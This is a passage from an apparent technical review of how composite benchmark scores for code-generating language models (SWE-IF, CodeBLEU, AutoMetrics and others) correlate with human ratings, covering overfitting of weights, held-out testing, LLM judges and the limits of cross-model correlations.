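The best mixture's built-in advantage over its parts, on the models used to choose the weights, is easy to calculate for regression. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a prediction accounts for, and for a regression on one score it is the square of the correlation. If a researcher adds a second score made of random numbers, R² rises on average by

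(1 − R²) / (n − 2)

where n is the number of models. The random score always happens to match some of the leftover variation, and it matches more when there are fewer models. Starting from a correlation of 0.70, or an R² of 0.49, the average rise has this effect:

| Number of models | Average rise in R² | Correlation after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.170 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 0.71 |
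| 100 | 0.005 | 0.70 |

With 30 models, adding a random score raises the correlation only slightly on average, but sometimes by much more. About one random score in twenty would raise it from 0.70 to 0.75 or more, above the 0.737 reached with the useful second score in the example. Limiting α to the range 0 to 1 halves the average rise, because it excludes random scores that would need a negative weight.

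The problem grows with the number of scores. Adding ten random scores to IF would raise R² by 0.18 on average and the correlation to about 0.82. With 28 random scores, the regression would fit all 30 ratings perfectly. Trying many candidate scores and reporting only the best inflates the fit in a similar way, even if the final formula contains just two scores.

### Testing the weights on other models

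The basic remedy is to choose the weights using some models and test them on others. In leave-one-out testing, a researcher removes one model, fits the weights and the line from composite to rating on the other 29, and predicts the removed model's rating. Repeating this for all 30 models gives each one a prediction from a fit that didn't include it. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to test IF alone the same way.

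Correlation is a risky way to judge these predictions. Predicting each rating as the average of the other 29 would produce a correlation of −1 with the true ratings, because removing a high rating lowers the average of the rest. A held-out R² is safer because it measures the size of the errors. It compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the training models' average rating, and it falls below zero when the predictions are worse than that guess.

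Actual accuracy can be far below expected accuracy. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) used models' scores on five benchmarks to predict their scores on others. One collection, BenchPress, covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but two thirds of the scores are missing. Based on the correlations estimated from it, the expected R² on new models was 0.756, but the actual R² was −0.085. For 5,452 models with complete results on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920.

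Removing one model at a time may still be too easy a test if the model's close relatives stay in the fit, so Smola also held out whole families. With the paper's recommended selection method, R² fell from 0.919 to 0.899 on MMLU, but from 0.719 to 0.382 on HELM Lite, a much smaller collection. To do the same with the SWE-IF data, a researcher would remove all seven OpenAI models, choose α on the other 23, and repeat this for each family.

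If the weights are fixed beforehand, all 30 models can be used to test the composite. Equal weights on standardised scores are the obvious choice. Standardising on the same 30 models doesn't spoil the test, because it doesn't use their human ratings. A researcher could also take the weights from an earlier study, as long as that study didn't include any of the 30 models.

Testing the weights on later models is the most realistic test, because people usually want to predict ratings for models that don't have any yet. Weights fitted to the September 2025 ratings could be tested on models released since then, although Arena has also changed how it calculates ratings. The test should compare the new models only with each other. Smola fitted predictions to 119 models from before January 2025 in a collection from Epoch AI and tested them on 158 later ones. R² was 0.635 when measured against the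 older models' average, but −0.963 when measured against the newer models' own average. The higher figure reflected the general improvement in models, and the predictions did not help tell the newer ones apart.

### 160 benchmarks and four models

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme example of fitting weights, with 160 benchmark scores for each of just four models. These were chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. A total of 2,104 paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7.

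The researchers then used regression to predict the average human marks from the benchmark scores. They fitted it to three of the four models, predicted the marks of the one left out, and repeated this for each model. Because there were many more scores than models, infinitely many sets of weights fit the three training models exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights would work for another model. Still, the predictions for the model left out were close to its actual marks for most kinds of request.

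That is better evidence than an in-sample fit, but the four models were similar in design and differed mainly in size. Most benchmark scores and most human marks rise with size, so almost any mixture of benchmarks could roughly predict the human marks of a model left out of the fit. The test can't show whether the same weights would work for another company's models, which might follow instructions better at the same size. Coding may also be an exception, because when Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the main pattern in the correlations, the human marks for conversations about code fell into a small group largely unrelated to the rest.

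With only four models, strong correlations can also easily arise by chance. Two unrelated rankings of four models match perfectly one time in 24. The study compares 160 benchmark scores with 55 sets of human marks, or 8,800 pairs, so about 370 pairs would match perfectly if all the rankings were random. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other models because the sample is small and they assume a linear relation. They also decline to draw strong conclusions from the weights about which benchmarks matter most.

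## Other composites for code, and single scores that rival them

The SWE-IF composite has been compared with human ratings on only one set of 30 models. Other researchers have combined different automatic scores for code and compared them with different kinds of human judgment. Three checks apply to each composite: whether it beat the best single score, how many models or answers the comparison covers, and whether the researchers tested the weights on data they hadn't used to choose them.

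### Four ways to compare code with a reference

*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a composite score designed to work without running the code. It compares a model's answer with a reference solution in four ways. The first is BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts matching word sequences. The second is a version of BLEU that gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other words. The third compares the two programs' syntax trees, which show how statements nest inside each other, ignoring variable names. The fourth compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others.

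Each part can catch something that the others miss. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function for calculating an average returns the wrong variable. Its text is almost identical to the reference (a BLEU score of 95) and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but its data flow differs. All four parts still depend on the reference, so the recursive `fib(n)` would score lower if the reference used a loop.

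Ren and colleagues tried the composite on three tasks: writing Java methods from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. They had three or four systems for each task, counting human programmers as one of the translation systems. Ten people marked 50 outputs from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the Pearson correlations between each score and the average human marks:

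| Score | Writing | Translation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| BLEU with extra weight on keywords | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.985 |
| Syntax tree | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data flow | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Exact match with the reference | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |

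On all three tasks, CodeBLEU with equal weights beats BLEU, but data flow alone beats both. Ren and colleagues then compared seven sets of weights. The first set gave the two text parts 0.4 each and the two structural parts 0.1 each, and the rest shifted weight to the structural parts in steps until the shares were reversed. The last set, 0.1/0.1/0.4/0.4, did best, and they recommend it for general use.

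Even with those weights, one of the four parts beats the composite on each task. The syntax-tree score does so on writing and translation, and keyword-weighted BLEU does so on bug fixing. Exact match, which isn't part of CodeBLEU, correlates almost perfectly with the marks for bug fixing. Ren and colleagues explain that a bug in this data usually has only one fix, and the graders marked each answer against it.

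The recommended weights are also the most extreme of the seven sets, so the best mixture may give the text parts even less weight. Ren and colleagues chose the weights on the same systems they used to report the results. This should have favored the composite, but its best part still outperformed it.

However, these differences are too small to support a ranking of the scores. BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU all put the systems in the same order as the human graders on every task, so their Spearman and Kendall correlations are exactly 1. Their Pearson correlations differ only because the gaps between the systems' scores differ. If the graders had given the second writing system an average of 2.09 instead of 1.99, the Pearson correlation for CodeBLEU with equal weights would have been 0.991 instead of 0.977, a bigger change than the one from tuning the weights.

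Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.35 to almost 1 for a correlation of 0.981 across four systems. For three systems it gives no interval, because it would divide by zero. With three systems, two unrelated, normally distributed scores would correlate above 0.98 about 6% of the time.

Ren and colleagues also divided each system's 500 test outputs into 20 blocks and found that CodeBLEU separated the systems consistently across blocks. This is good evidence that the score is stable, but a stable score can still differ from human judgments.

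### The same composite with other graders

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) compared CodeBLEU with five other similarity scores on new human grades. Its main data set, CoNaLa, has short Python problems from the question site Stack Overflow, most of them solvable in one line. Five models answered 472 problems, and programmers graded how helpful each answer was from 0 to 4, with an average of 4.5 grades per answer. The table shows the results for CodeBLEU and for ChrF, which counts matching runs of one to six characters and doesn't use the structure of code. The human grades are rescaled to 0–100.

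| Model | Human grade | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 59.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 |
| TranX, pretrained and reranked | 40.1 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| TranX, pretrained | 35.2 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| TranX | 26.7 | 33.0 | 28.3 |
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.7 | 31.0 | 17.5 |

Both scores rank the five models in the same order as the human grades. But CodeBLEU gives the bottom four nearly the same score, although people graded the best of those four more than four times as high as the worst. The Pearson correlation with the human grades, calculated from these averages, is 0.89 for CodeBLEU and 0.996 for ChrF.

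Five models make only ten pairs, so Evtikhiev and Sokolov added synthetic models. They made each by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's answers with better or worse answers to the same problems. For every pair of models, they checked whether the automatic score and the human grades led to the same conclusion about which model, if either, was significantly better. CodeBLEU led to a different conclusion than the human grades on 16.5% of pairs, and ChrF did on 8.5%.

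The gap was larger on a second data set, in which two models wrote Python classes for 66 cards from the game Hearthstone. CodeBLEU disagreed with the graders on 62.5% of model pairs and ChrF on 28.3%. Nearly all of CodeBLEU's errors were missed differences. It showed no significant difference in 356 of the 435 pairs, but in three quarters of those the graders did find one. Because all the models in these pairs were derived from two real ones, the 435 pairs are much weaker evidence than 435 independent pairs would be.

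Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, used the CoNaLa grades for an item-level comparison. They also added a score of their own, which a neural network learns from examples of requests, code and grades. These are the Pearson correlations with the human grades of single answers:

| Score | What it does | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Counts shared word sequences | 0.29 |
| CodeBLEU | Combines four similarity scores | 0.42 |
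| ChrF | Counts shared runs of characters | 0.63 |
| ICE-Score | Asks a language model to grade the code | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-1 | Counts shared single words | 0.64 |
| CodeBERTScore | Compares code using a trained language model | 0.66 |
| MATCH | Predicts grades from the request and the code | 0.74 |

CodeBLEU improves on BLEU, as Ren and colleagues had found, but counting shared single words works much better. CodeBLEU's structural parts may have little to compare in a one-line program. MATCH has an advantage over the others because Ghoummaid and colleagues trained it on some of the CoNaLa grades before testing it on the rest. Its Kendall correlation of 0.568 is still slightly below CodeBERTScore's 0.577.

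### Credit for code that nearly works

Pass rate treats an answer with one small mistake the same as an answer that is completely wrong. A programmer may not, because the small mistake takes a few seconds to fix. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, built a composite around this idea:

combined score = min(1, PASS + edit similarity)

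PASS is 1 if an answer passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Edit similarity is 1 minus the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the answer into the reference solution, divided by the length of the longer text. The composite adds the two scores and caps the sum at 1, so every passing answer gets 1 and a failing answer gets its edit similarity.

Suppose a model writes the loop version of `fib(n)` but ends it with `return b` instead of `return a`. The function fails because it returns 1 for `fib(0)` and 89 for `fib(10)`. Only one of its 87 characters is wrong, so its edit similarity and combined score are both 0.99, whereas a gate would give it zero.

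To test the score, Dibia and colleagues recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company and kept the results from 46. The programmers rated 290 answers from five models to 60 HumanEval problems, using a scale from 1 to 5 for how useful each answer would be as a starting point. The combined score had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the ratings, compared with about 0.62 for passing tests and 0.48 for edit similarity.

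The composite did better because many answers that failed the tests were still useful. Of the 77 answers that passed, only two had an average rating below 3 ("somewhat useful"), but 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) were rated 3 or higher. Among the failing answers, those far from the reference were mostly rated as having little value, while ratings for the closer ones were more mixed. Edit similarity therefore gave some indication of which failing answers were useful, which the test results could not.

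With 290 answers, the combined score's lead of 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be significant under the Williams test even if the combined score and passing tests correlated only 0.7 with each other. The test somewhat overstates the evidence, because there are up to five answers to the same problem. The formula has no weights to fit, but Dibia and colleagues designed it after studying these same ratings and didn't try it on new ones. It does about as well as a fitted sum would. If passing tests and edit similarity correlated 0.4 with each other, the best weighted sum would correlate 0.67 with the ratings.

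The choice of problems probably made the lead larger than it would be in ordinary use. On the largest model, passing tests and edit similarity agreed for 70% of the HumanEval problems, meaning that the answer either passed and was closer to the reference than usual or failed and was further away. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study the disagreements, so they drew 20 problems where the model passed with low similarity, 20 where it failed with high similarity, and 20 where the two scores agreed. Disagreements made up two thirds of this sample instead of 30%. A second score can help only where it differs from the first, so the sample gave edit similarity more chances to help.

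The programmers also saw the reference solution next to each answer. They rated usefulness after learning which of the two the model had written. Edit similarity measures closeness to that reference, so showing it may have made similar answers seem more useful. A programmer at work would have no reference to compare with.

The lead should also shrink as models improve. Only 27% of the answers in this study passed their tests. If 95% had passed, the combined score would be 1 for nearly every answer and almost identical to PASS. SWE-IF's instruction score, by contrast, is meant to distinguish between answers that all work, which matters more when most answers do.

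### Readability and review time

A more recent composite, the Human-Centric Composite Score, combines readability, how well the code matches a developer's style, and how easy the code is to review. It does not include tests. *Beyond Pass@k*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the score along with a benchmark of 1,800 coding tasks with review notes from 120 developers.

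Across six model families, the composite has a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1. Models that pass more tests also tend to write code that scores well for readability, style and ease of review. The correlation compares two ways of scoring models, so it doesn't measure agreement with people. With six models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.99.

Such a close correlation would leave little room for combining the two scores to improve the prediction. If pass rate correlated 0.70 with arena ratings, for example, the Human-Centric Composite Score would have to correlate more than 0.64 (0.92 × 0.70) with them before adding any of it to pass rate helped.

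The evidence about people comes from a separate experiment on code review. Reviewers spent 28% less time on average on code optimized for the composite, and the share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points. A vote might not capture these practical benefits, but the experiment doesn't show which answer people would choose, or whether optimizing for readability alone would have worked as well. Training a model on pairs of answers ranked by the composite raised the model's composite score by 16 points and lowered its pass rate by only one percentage point. However, a model trained on a score will usually improve on that score whether or not people like the result.

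### Weights learned from people

*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) puts many existing scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 and uses two automated methods to combine them. Bayesian optimization tries a set of weights, measures how well the weighted sum agrees with human scores, and uses the results so far to choose the next set. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so it can find combinations that a weighted sum can't express.

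Winata and colleagues developed the method for summarization, translation, question answering, image captioning and general chat, and kept training data separate from test data. Their baseline, an equal-weight combination of scores, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.15 with human ratings of news summaries, while a single score from GPT-4 as a judge had 0.42. Averaging a few good scores equally with many poor ones can remove most of the good scores' value.

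Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, tested learned composites on code as well. Their system is meant for new tasks with fewer than 100 human judgments. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes 17 new scores, each of which asks a language model to judge an answer in a particular way.
2. A search picks the most relevant scores from these 17 and a bank of 48 existing ones.
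3. A regression on the human judgments sets the weights and keeps only the scores with the largest ones.
4. The system writes a report that lists the chosen scores and their weights.

The third step uses partial least squares, a form of regression that suits a small number of judgments and many overlapping scores. In its simplest version, each standardized score gets a weight proportional to its correlation with the human judgments. Ridge regression with a very large penalty does the same. These weights are more stable, but they don't account for correlations among the scores, so several scores that measure nearly the same thing can dominate the total.

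For code, Ryan and colleagues used RealHumanEval, a set of 5,204 suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected. The table shows each method's Kendall correlation with the programmers' choices. Some methods need a language model as a judge, so results are given for two judges.

| Method | With GPT-4o mini | With Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMetrics | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| DnA-Eval, with criteria and weights chosen by a language model | 0.152 | 0.071 |
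| One language-model judge | 0.069 | 0.025 |

Three other methods don't use these judges. The best existing single score, which Ryan and colleagues selected on separate validation data, reached 0.138. A language model trained to predict the choices reached 0.049, and MetaMetrics with boosting reached 0.025.

AutoMetrics has the highest correlation with either judge, beating the best existing score by 0.022 with one and 0.007 with the other. The error bars are small, but they cover only the variation over five runs of each method, not the uncertainty from the choice of suggestions. All the correlations are weak. Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion probably depends on many things besides the code, such as whether the suggestion appears at a convenient moment.

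MetaMetrics shows that a composite with fitted weights can do much worse than a single well-chosen score. Its component scores were designed for other kinds of text, and boosting can overfit. DnA-Eval almost matched AutoMetrics when it used GPT-4o mini, even though its weights came from a language model rather than human judgments. It did only half as well with Qwen3 32B. At least in this comparison, the quality of the component scores seems to matter more than how precisely the weights are fitted.

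Learned weights didn't always help outside code either. With GPT-4o mini, AutoMetrics had a correlation of −0.03 with people's ratings of travel plans, while the single judge had 0.20. That data set has only 72 ratings, so neither figure is precise. For ratings of chatbot helpfulness, also with GPT-4o mini, AutoMetrics had a correlation of 0.324, while the best existing score had 0.327.

### One judge in place of several scores

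A language model can judge code without separate scores for function and instruction-following. Zhuo and colleagues gave their judges the user's request, both answers and, in one version of the test, the results of running the code. The prompt told each judge to prioritize whether an answer correctly did everything the user had asked, and also to consider efficiency, readability and design. Such a judge is in effect a composite, but nobody directly sets the weight of each criterion, and the weights may differ from one request to the next.

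The BigCodeReward test measures how often 15 language models pick the same verdict as the person who voted on BigCodeArena. The verdict can be A, B or a tie, so random guessing would match a third of the votes. When shown the results of running the code, the models matched between 46% and 66% of the votes. The best, the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B, matched 66.2%, up from 58.7% when it saw only the code. GPT-4o mini matched 64.5%, slightly more than the larger GPT-4o. The two human experts who rechecked some of the votes matched 80% and 86%.

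Part of the gap may exist because the judges received one screenshot of each program as it first appeared, while people could click through it and type into it. Qwen2.5-VL matched 77% of the votes on diagrams, which usually don't need clicking, and 63% on problem solving, where the result is often just a few lines of output.

Judges also seem to handle some verdicts much worse than others. Zhuo and colleagues report macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the three verdicts equally, even if one is rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 64% of votes, but its macro F1 was only 49%. The difference suggests it often failed on one kind of verdict, probably ties.

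AutoCodeArena, also by Zhuo and colleagues, ranks models by an AI judge's verdicts. Each model answers 600 requests, selected to match the mix of topics on BigCodeArena. The system runs the code, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares each result with GPT-4.1's answer to the same request. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the verdicts into scores, much as it does with human votes. GPT-5 came first by a wide margin, ahead of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhuo and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the ranking in case it favored its own answers, but kept other Claude models.

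Only three of the ranked models (o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) also had human votes on BigCodeArena, too few for a useful correlation between the two rankings. The BigCodeReward results can't replace that comparison, because a judge's accuracy on single votes doesn't show how well it ranks models.

A single judge beat a composite in one comparison and lost to one in another. On the CoNaLa answers, the judge ICE-Score had a correlation of 0.64 with human grades, compared with 0.42 for the composite CodeBLEU. On RealHumanEval, the composite AutoMetrics did more than twice as well as a single judge. These results are compatible because CodeBLEU combines four weak measures of similarity, while AutoMetrics can include several judges with more specific questions and weights them using human choices. Neither comparison includes a sum of pass rate and instruction following. To test whether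 a judge could replace that sum, researchers could have it rank the 30 models Zhong and colleagues used, then compare its correlation with arena ratings to the sum's.

### The results side by side

The table compares each composite with the best single score in the same study. Correlations are Pearson's unless marked otherwise, and can't be compared between rows because the tasks and human judgments differ. The table omits the Human-Centric Composite Score because its correlation of 0.92 is with pass rate rather than human judgments.

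| Composite | Human judgment | Data | Composite's correlation | Best single score | Weights tested on new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU, writing (Ren and colleagues) | Marks from 1 to 5 | 4 systems | 0.981 | 0.985, syntax tree | No |
| CodeBLEU, translation | Marks from 1 to 5 | 4 systems | 0.975 | 0.977, syntax tree | No |
| CodeBLEU, bug fixing | Marks from 1 to 5 | 3 systems | 0.980 | 0.999, exact match | No |
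| CodeBLEU on CoNaLa (Evtikhiev and Sokolov) | Helpfulness from 0 to 4 | 5 models | 0.89 | 0.996, ChrF | Yes |
| CodeBLEU on CoNaLa (Ghoummaid and colleagues) | Helpfulness from 0 to 4 | Single answers from 5 models | 0.42 | 0.74, MATCH | Yes |
| Capped sum (Dibia and colleagues) | Usefulness from 1 to 5 | 290 answers | 0.70 | 0.62, passing tests | No weights, but formula designed on the same data |
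| AutoMetrics (Ryan and colleagues) | Suggestions accepted or rejected | Set of 5,204 suggestions | 0.145 to 0.160 (Kendall) | 0.138 (Kendall) | Yes |
| MetaMetrics, as tested by Ryan and colleagues | Suggestions accepted or rejected | Set of 5,204 suggestions | 0.025 (Kendall) | 0.138 (Kendall) | Yes |
| SWE-IF | Arena ratings | 30 models | Highest at α = 0.4 | Lower than the composite | No, chosen on the same 30 models |

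## What a correlation across models says about what people want

IF has a higher Spearman correlation with arena ratings than Func does on the practical tasks of Big-SWE-IF, but a lower one on the contest problems of Live-SWE-IF. Zhong and colleagues conclude from this that people care a lot about non-functional instructions in everyday coding, while correctness matters most in competitive programming.

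Both comparisons use the same arena ratings, so the votes can't support that contrast. Only the benchmark changed, so the difference comes from the automatic scores. Func may do badly on Big-SWE-IF because it barely separates the models, 29 of which score within nine percentage points of each other. Pass rates on the contest problems run from 22% to 85%, so chance errors of a point or two matter much less there.

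### A second score may just measure ability better

Stronger models tend to do better at most things, including passing tests, following style rules and pleasing voters. A combined score could therefore predict votes well even if no voter considered whether the code followed instructions.

Suppose arena ratings depend only on a model's general ability, Func correlates 0.6 with ability, IF correlates 0.7 with it, and the two scores' errors are unrelated. The scores then correlate 0.42 with each other (0.6 × 0.7), and their best mixture correlates 0.78 with the ratings, which is higher than either score alone because some of their errors cancel out. Replacing IF with a chemistry exam that also correlated 0.7 with ability, and whose errors were unrelated to Func's, would improve the prediction just as much.

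Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how much of models' performance a single number can explain. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and predict every score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent and an added steepness parameter. The estimate of C is 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting and 1.77 for GPT-4o. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 2, the formula predicts 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o.

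Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81. The capability number also predicted an outside measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. R² was 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Pooled scores therefore predicted task length better than the typical single score did, but task length is not a measure of human preference. A few single benchmarks predicted task length better than the pooled scores, but each covered 13 models or fewer.

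General ability doesn't fully explain how models perform on code. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula's predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Ho and colleagues treat as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for coding. Arena ratings show a similar exception. Claude Opus 4's capability estimate is 2.26, far below GPT-5's, yet Claude leads GPT-5 by 14 points in the style-controlled coding ratings. (Without style control, GPT-5 leads by 10.) IF also ranks Claude first, which fits the idea that voters reward following instructions, but Func ranks Claude first too.

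*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different things. Across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, tests of capability often did not show this pattern. For example, rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Instruction following is not one of the study's four capability concepts, so the study leaves open whether IF measures something separate.

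The study shows that a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures. BBQ is a set of questions meant to detect social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. An instruction-following (IF) verifier has the same ambiguity. A model can break a limit on branches because it ignores instructions or because it can't find a simpler way to write the function.

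### Telling the explanations apart

One test is to replace IF with a score that has nothing to do with instructions and see whether the composite does as well. The SWE-IF data allow a rough version, using the pass rate on contest problems as the replacement:

| Model | Arena rating | Func | IF | Contest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1481 | 51.1 | 88.8 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1467 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 71.5 |
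| DeepSeek V3 | 1431 | 50.2 | 67.9 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1352 | 49.8 | 77.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1332 | 40.0 | 66.0 | 29.3 |

The contest pass rate and IF both have a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the ratings, but the contest pass rate has a Pearson correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.70 for IF. The unweighted average of Func and the contest pass rate ranks all five models in the voters' order, which no mixture of Func and IF can do. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku gives Pearson correlations of 0.96 for the contest pass rate and 0.79 for IF.

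Nine models that weren't chosen at random can't settle this question. The contest pass rate is also a coding score, and voters may value skill at hard problems for its own sake. A stricter test would use a benchmark on an unrelated subject, such as general knowledge. That benchmark should correlate with Func about as strongly as IF does, because a score that overlaps less with Func has more room to improve predictions. If it improved predictions for new models as much as IF, the SWE-IF result would be weak evidence that voters care about instruction following.

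Another test removes general ability from both IF and the ratings, then checks whether they still agree. Let r be IF's correlation with the ratings, g its correlation with a measure of ability, and h the correlation between ability and the ratings. The correlation that remains is

(r − g·h) / √[(1 − g²)(1 − h²)]

For example, if r = 0.70, h = 0.85 and g = 0.75, the remaining correlation is only 0.18, so ability accounts for nearly all of IF's agreement with voters. If g is 0.50 instead, the remaining correlation is 0.60, so IF must also capture something else that voters reward. With thirty models, any such estimate would be rough at best, since the 95% interval around 0.18 would run from about −0.20 to 0.51.

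Desai and colleagues propose a similar correction for future work. They would measure ability by the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. For this purpose, the sum should leave out instruction-following benchmarks, because including them would remove part of what the correction is supposed to test.

### From models to single votes

Even if IF passed both tests, that wouldn't show that people choose the answer that obeys them. Suppose voters compare models A and B on 100 requests, each with one instruction. A obeys 80 of the instructions, B obeys 50, and A wins 60 votes. IF ranks the two models as the voters do. Very different voters could produce those totals:

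| Which answers obey | Requests | A's wins if voters ignore instructions | A's wins if voters care about instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| Only A's | 40 | 24 | 34 |
| Only B's | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Neither | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Voters who ignore instructions pick A's answer 60% of the time in every row, perhaps because its code works more often. In the 50 cases where only one answer follows the instructions, these voters choose that answer 28 times, and it wins more than half the votes only because it is usually A's. Voters who care about instructions choose it 43 times. The same could happen with thirty models. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a pattern across groups also holds for the individual cases within them.

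The instructions SWE-IF checks also come mostly from a linter's rules, not from arena voters. A visitor who asked LMArena for a budget calculator probably didn't ask it to limit the number of branches in the code. IF can help predict that visitor's vote only if models that follow linter rules are also better at what the visitor asked for. That is a plausible assumption about models, but it doesn't show what voters want.

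### What predicts a single choice

Testing this properly requires votes on answers that researchers can also score, as Dibia and colleagues had for their capped sum. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 votes from each of three settings. In code completion, programmers chose between two suggestions in their editor. In chat, they compared two replies on Chatbot Arena. In code editing, they highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two edited versions.

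Mittal and colleagues had 13 language models guess each vote from the request, the surrounding code and both answers. The judges saw each pair twice, with the answers in opposite order. These are the best results in each setting, counting only the pairs where a judge stuck to its choice:

| Setting | Best judge | Votes matched | Pairs with a consistent choice | Human annotators' match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
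| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 82% | 83% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56% | 57% | 67% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67% | 36% | 70% |

Random guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time, so the best judges beat chance by 6 to 18 percentage points. Even these margins overstate their ability, because the best chat judge changed its choice on nearly two thirds of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

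The last column shows how often the majority of a group of human annotators agreed with the original voter. These figures suggest that many votes are hard for anyone to predict, but each is based on only 30 examples. The 67% for editing, for example, is compatible with a true figure from about 49% to 81%. Func and IF give much less information about an answer than these judges had, so a weighted sum of the two seems unlikely to predict single votes well.

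Mittal and colleagues also estimated which qualities affect people's choices. They listed ways in which answers differ, such as clarity or error handling, and had a language model mark which answer in each pair was better on each. They then used separate regressions to estimate how strongly each quality predicted the human votes and each judge's choices. The weights for people and judges differed significantly on eight qualities. In completion, judges gave more weight than people did to whether the code's logic matched its purpose and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In chat, they gave more weight to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem.

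Following instructions was a distinguishing quality for editing and chat but not for completion, where programmers don't write a request. Correctness, clarity and conciseness were distinguishing qualities in all three. This fits the idea that following instructions matters to people who have given them, and it is a reason not to use the same value of α for every kind of coding. The weights are less certain because they depend on how accurately a language model marked the answers.

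### How far experts differ

People may also want opposite things. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to compare 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair solved the same problem but differed in comments, modularity, computational complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first snippet) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

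One pair contained two recursive Fibonacci functions, one with a few comments and the other with a comment on nearly every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, giving it a 5, while the other two gave the pair a 1. Such splits were common:

| Difference between the snippets | Average gap between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
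| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

If experts had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average gap between two ratings would have been 1.94. That comparison is rough, because ratings that cluster at one part of the scale differ less even by chance. Still, the experts' ratings of comments agreed barely more than random numbers would. The experts were aware of the difference, since the task described it to them and they had all passed a test of spotting such differences.

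No fixed rule about comments can please both people who want few and people who want many. A model that comments as each user asks could, which is perhaps the best argument for measuring instruction following. But users would have to say what they want, and an instruction-following score based on other people's rules is only indirect evidence of whether the model would follow theirs.

In the study, GPT-5 mini matched the experts well overall but poorly on single items. The distribution of its ratings was similar to the experts', and closer to it than those of the four other models that rated the snippets. But its rating for a given pair differed from the experts' mean by 1.85 points on average, a larger difference than for three of those four models.

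### Training on a composite

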